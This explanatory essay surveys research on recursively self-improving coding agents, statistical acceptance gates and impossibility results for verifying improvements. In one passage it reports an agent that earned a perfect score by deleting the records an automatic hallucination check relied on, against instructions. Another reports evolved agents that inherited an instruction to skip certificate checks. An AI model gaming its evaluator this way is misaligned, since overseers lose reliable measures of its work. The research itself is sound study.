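A Gödel machine adopts a rewrite only after proving that it raises utility. The working systems named after it instead run the rewritten program on a set of tasks and measure how well it does.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that without restrictive assumptions, nobody can prove in practice that a change to an AI system will help. Their example is a coding agent, a program in which a language model writes and edits code. The effect of adding a tool for running tests depends on the model's training and on the tasks, even though the tool looks like an improvement. A tool that suits one set-up may confuse the agent in another. In 2026 AI systems produced machine-checked proofs millions of lines long, so the harder part is stating a true theorem about a language model, its users and whatever tasks they bring.

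### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model whose parameters stay fixed. The agent has a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. It can rewrite its own tools, prompts and working methods, but not the model. Every usable version goes into an archive, and each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
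2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds this feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on coding tasks and archives it if it runs and can still edit code.

A new agent can enter the archive without outscoring its parent. In the lineage of the best agent, the agents at rounds 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents. Requiring a higher score at every step would have cut off that lineage.

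After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the share of problems solved on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real Python projects, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. A separate run raised the share on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were ordinary engineering. For example, one agent replaced a tool that overwrote whole files with one that edits a chosen passage. Later agents made several attempts at a problem and had a model pick the best.

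These gains extended beyond the conditions of the search. Running on the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of problems, against 19.0% for the starting agent. It also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used to select it.

Part of a measured gain can still be luck. On the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, the score rose by 24 points, from 14.0% to 38.0%, but on the full benchmark the gain was only 16.5 points. Picking the highest scorer favours agents that happened to do well on the test. Suppose 80 agents can each solve exactly half of all tasks, and each is tested on its own random sample of 50. On average, the best score will be about 67%.

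Zhang and colleagues also report a case where the score rose without the intended improvement. They asked the system to stop its agents from inventing the results of tools they had not used. One agent soon reached the perfect score of 2.0 but still invented results. It had removed the records that the automatic check relied on, despite an instruction to leave them alone. Another agent legitimately reduced the fault and scored 1.67. The researchers had hidden the checking code from these agents, and cases like the first were more frequent when agents could see it.

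### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses an agent's coding score to decide how promising it is as a parent. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found a mismatch between this score and an agent's potential for further self-improvement. Their system therefore pools the results of an agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 6 of 10 tasks but its descendants solve 8 of 40, while agent B solves 4 of 10 and its descendants 24 of 40. The pooled results are 14 of 50 for A and 28 of 50 for B, so the system will usually rewrite B next.

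According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Huxley paper proves that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true value of this kind of measure could simulate a Gödel machine. A real system has only an estimate from tests. It doesn't have to prove that its successors reason soundly, so it avoids the Löbian obstacle, but it can learn how good a line of descendants is only by building and running some of them.

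In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed the evidence an agent receives before it rewrites itself. The agent may get records from two different tasks, or another agent's attempt at the same task, instead of the record of a single failure. They compared this system with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, using the same model and the same number of tests and rewrites. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. The last two rows show results on other benchmarks for agents that had evolved on Polyglot.

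| Benchmark | Starting agent | Huxley | Mendel |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3 | 73.3 | 78.3 |
| Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8 | 77.9 | 93.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16.7 | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7 | 43.3 | 55.0 |

The Huxley agent gained 27.1 points on the benchmark that guided its evolution but lost 3.4 on SWE-bench Pro. The loss could be due to chance, since Liu and colleagues used subsets of the benchmarks and few independent runs.

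Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, repeated each search twelve times and scored the chosen agent on tasks not used in the search. Huxley's selection rule improved on the starting agent by 3.7 to 6.6 points, depending on the model and the benchmark. A new method, which predicts the value of a rewrite before running it, gained 4.3 to 7.8 points. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Liu and colleagues, because the starting agents and budgets differ, but they show modest gains that do not depend on one lucky run.

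### Benchmarks as utility specifications

A benchmark used to select rewrites is a utility function. If Z is a task drawn from some distribution and r(s, Z) is the score of program s on it, between 0 and 1, the utility of s is

U(s) = E[r(s, Z)].

Whoever chooses the tasks, the grader and the time limit determines U. Zhang and colleagues openly state their key assumption that a higher coding score indicates a better coder, which in turn indicates a better ability to self-improve. They warn that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, the loop could amplify misalignment over generations. If two agents write code that passes every test, but one agent's code has a security hole, both agents have the same utility and selection does not favor the safe one.

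A benchmark can even favour agents with a security flaw. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes an extension of the Darwin Gödel Machine in which the procedure that proposes rewrites can also be rewritten. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* reports that Roesner and Kohno gave this system a contaminated benchmark whose tasks involved websites with untrusted security certificates. The system added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later agents inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless new tasks, even after further evolution on a clean benchmark.

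The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) treats every self-improvement loop as a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment, and treats the quality of that signal as the limit on how far the loop can improve the agent. Roesner and Kohno's result suggests that a bad signal can harm the agent as well as limit its progress, since it left a lasting fault that the starting agent did not have.

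One response is to evolve the evaluators along with the agents they score, as in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026). The objective stays fixed within each period of the search but can change between periods. This allows improvement on tasks such as writing papers, where no fixed benchmark can score the result directly. But a higher score in a later period may partly reflect the new evaluator, so comparing periods requires a separate, fixed measure.

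Published studies often lack such a measure. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined 90 studies that describe their systems as recursively self-improving. Only 60% tested the result on tasks they had not used for any selection, and only 22% independently evaluated two or more reruns of the whole process. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better method of improvement, four compared the earlier and later methods from the same starting point with the same budget. Chen and colleagues also cite a system whose own judge accepted more and more of its answers while their accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same.

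### The Statistical Gödel Machine

The simplest gate accepts any rewrite that scores higher than the current program. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) calls this gate greedy and gives an example in which an early gain is lost in later rounds. This can happen because a rewrite can score higher by chance. If a program solves half of all tasks and each version is tested on its own random sample of 50, a rewrite that has no effect will get the higher score 46% of the time. A slightly harmful rewrite will be accepted almost as often.

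Wu and colleagues designed the Statistical Gödel Machine to limit such mistakes. Its statistical certificates cover improvement "for a specified evaluation objective". The system separates proposing a rewrite from confirming it. The proposer may use any data and any method to pick a candidate. The system then fixes the candidate, the current program, the scoring rule and the statistical test before drawing new confirmation data. It adopts the candidate only if the test passes.

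Testing each candidate at the usual 5% error level would not be enough over a long run. With 100 useless candidates and independent tests, the chance of accepting at least one would be 99.4%. Wu and colleagues therefore divide a single error budget δ among all confirmation attempts. One way to do this is to give attempt k an error level of

αₖ = δ / [k(k + 1)].

For δ = 0.05, the first three levels are 0.025, 0.0083 and 0.0042, and the levels never add up to more than 0.05, however many attempts there are. If each test's chance of wrongly accepting a rewrite is no higher than its level, the chance of ever accepting a rewrite that is not an improvement is at most δ, even if later proposals depend on earlier results. So with probability at least 95%, every accepted rewrite raises U, provided that U never changes and the system installs the same program it tested.

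The price is more testing. Let μ be the true gain and β the acceptable chance of missing it. For one simple test, a sufficient number of paired comparisons between the two programs is anything above

(2/μ²) × (√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β))².

For a gain of 5 percentage points and a 10% chance of missing it, this comes to about 9,500 comparisons on the first attempt, 14,700 on the tenth and 20,100 on the hundredth. More efficient tests may need fewer. The Darwin Gödel Machine tested even its strongest agents on only 200 SWE-bench tasks. Certifying a 30-point gain would take about 260 comparisons, so 200 is nearly enough for a gain that large but far too few to certify most single steps.

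Wu and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on an image classifier that could adopt new learning rates, which control how fast it changes during training. Each confirmation used 25,000 random draws from a pool of images. The system adopted the first candidate, which was 11.9 points more accurate than the original. The second had looked 0.4 points better during development. In its confirmation, only the candidate was right 401 times and only the current model was right 405 times, so the system rejected it.

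The evidence for a shared error budget is weaker than the evidence for confirmation. In a simulated search for good settings in a numerical calculation, a gate that relied on eight preliminary comparisons accepted at least one non-improvement in 76.5% of runs. The Statistical Gödel Machine did so in none of 2,000 runs, using about nine times as many comparisons. But a separate 5% test for each candidate also made no mistakes and used fewer comparisons than the Statistical Gödel Machine. In four other simulations, the shared budget reduced mistakes from 3–4% of runs to about 0.2%. Almost all the mistakes it prevented were acceptances of rewrites that had no effect, and the system ended with lower utility than it did with separate tests.

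A certificate also covers less than Schmidhuber's target theorem. The theorem compares a rewrite with everything the present software might find later, while a certificate compares only the two programs as they are now. Requiring one would therefore rule out rewrites that temporarily lower performance, like some of those that led to the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent.

The system cannot rewrite its evaluator, its access to confirmation data, its test or its record of the error budget. Wu and colleagues call these the protected verification layer, and changing any of them requires a new argument that the guarantee still holds. They also say that the method cannot repair a misspecified objective. If the objective at the water plant were the sensor's reports, the program that keeps the sensor in a jar would pass confirmation easily, and more data would strengthen the certificate. A certified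 gain is a gain for people only if the score and people's judgement satisfy the transfer condition.

### A limit on what the agent can become

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, ask when an agent that changes its own learning method can still learn from data. They count an agent as able to learn if, for every possible source of data, enough examples will probably bring its error close to the lowest error any of its available predictors could achieve.

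The answer depends on capacity, measured by the VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that a set of predictors can label in every possible way. Suppose a predictor labels points on a line as positive or negative according to the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 3 can change sign at most three times, so these predictors can give any four points every combination of labels, but cannot do this for five. Their VC dimension is therefore 4, and each extra degree adds 1.

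An agent that raises the degree whenever this improves its fit can eventually match any labels, including random ones, so a perfect fit gives no reason to expect success on new examples. Wang and colleagues prove that the agent can still learn if and only if the set of all predictors it could reach through its rewrites has a finite VC dimension.

Limiting each version separately is not enough. Suppose every version of an agent contains one fixed table of answers, so its VC dimension is 0. If the agent can reach every possible table by rewriting itself, it can still match any data by choosing the right version.

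The proposed Two-Gate safeguard accepts a rewrite only if it passes two checks. The new predictors must belong to a set with limited capacity, which the designer fixes before seeing the validation data. The measured error must also fall by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the largest likely difference between measured and true error in that set, and τ is the smallest improvement worth having. The measured error can be off by ε for the old predictor and by ε for the new one, so the true error falls by at least τ.

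For example, with ε = 0.02 and τ = 0.01, the measured error has to fall by 0.05. If the true error starts at 0.30 and the best predictor in the set has an error of 0.10, the agent can make at most 20 accepted rewrites. Unlike the Statistical Gödel Machine, Two-Gate can reuse its validation data, because ε covers every predictor in the set at once.

The guarantee assumes that the examples are independent and come from a fixed source. An agent that acts on the world can break this assumption by changing which problems it meets. The agent must also be unable to weaken the gate, since a looser capacity limit may raise its utility. Wang and colleagues note that any mechanism that protects the gate must itself be protected, and they do not claim to have solved this. An agent without a capacity limit will not necessarily fail in practice, because the theorem concerns the worst possible source of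 data.

### Why no automatic gate is always right

No gate can avoid all these compromises, because Moser and colleagues proved that no gate that always halts can accept all real improvements and nothing else. Their proof measures quality by giving a program the input 0. The program scores 1 if it outputs 1, and 0 if it outputs anything else or runs forever. If a program p scores 0, a candidate q is an improvement on p exactly when q scores 1.

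Suppose someone has built a perfect gate. One can then write a candidate q that runs the gate on the proposal to replace p with q, and does the opposite of what the decision calls for:

- If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0. It scores 0, so the gate has accepted a program that is no improvement.
- If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1. It scores 1, so the gate has rejected a real improvement.

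The gate is wrong either way. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about programs, lets q refer to its own code, as the construction requires. The same argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as one achievable score is higher than another. Each half of the requirement is trivial by itself, since a gate can avoid accepting bad rewrites by rejecting everything, or avoid missing good ones by accepting everything.

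A weaker requirement is that a search procedure return one improvement whenever the list of proposals contains one. It need not judge every candidate. Moser and colleagues let the search read the code of the program that generates the list. They then construct a generator whose first proposal is a new flipping candidate and whose other proposals are all copies of p. The flipping candidate scores 0 if the search returns it and 1 otherwise. When it scores 1, it is the only improvement on the list, and the search has missed it.

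Randomness does not help either. Keeping the gate secret makes it harder for a proposer to construct the flipping candidate, but the candidate still exists, and a proposer can learn to predict the gate from its past decisions. A gate with memory may behave differently each time, but for every state of its memory there is a candidate on which it fails. The theorems do not apply to a gate that consults a person, so they leave open how well a person would judge.

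If its axioms are sound, a gate that requires proofs, like the Gödel machine's, accepts only improvements, but it misses infinitely many of them. A computer can list everything the gate would ever accept by going through all proofs in turn. No computer can list all real improvements, because some of them replace a program that runs forever, and no general method can confirm that a program will never halt. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, adding them to the list of accepted programs would produce a complete list of improvements, which is impossible.

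### Drift under a time limit

Guarantees are possible again if the gate considers at most B proposals, gives the generator a fixed time to produce each one, and runs each candidate for at most T steps. The gate can then try every proposal and return the first that scores higher within T steps. The flipping candidate no longer works because it would have to run this whole search inside itself, which takes more than T steps, so it runs out of time and scores 0.

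This gate always measures the score within the time limit correctly, but it can be wrong about the score without a limit. Moser and colleagues show how much the two scores can diverge, using programs that involve no self-reference or attempt to deceive the gate. In an example with ten tasks, the tested score counts correct answers within the limit, and the true score counts correct answers however long they take. The first program gets every task right but is always too slow. Each rewrite makes one slow answer fast and breaks another slow answer, which raises the tested score by one and lowers the true score by one.

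| Accepted updates | Right and fast | Right but slow | Wrong | Tested score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts all five updates because each one raises the tested score. That score rises from 0 to 5 while the true score falls from 10 to 5. Statistical confirmation would not prevent this, because the gains in the tested score are real.

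People have to decide which score matters. The updates gave five more useful answers to someone who needs each answer within the time limit, but five fewer to someone who can wait overnight. In this case, the time limit, a seemingly technical detail of the test, determines whether the updates count as progress.

These are worst-case results, and Moser and colleagues are careful not to overstate them. The results do not show that self-improvement is impossible, that useful gates cannot exist for restricted kinds of rewrite, or that any existing system is broken. The flipping candidate depends on the gate's decision, so the construction fails for a system whose proposals cannot depend on that decision. The five drifting updates are also hand-built, and the proof does not estimate how often a real search would produce similar ones.

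Real systems already have time limits and finite numbers of proposals, so drift is the more practical concern. Moser and colleagues suggest using a short time limit for routine updates and occasionally retesting with a longer one. In the ten-task example, a single longer test after the fifth update would reveal the whole loss. No one yet knows how fast drift can grow when the proposer adapts to the schedule of longer tests.
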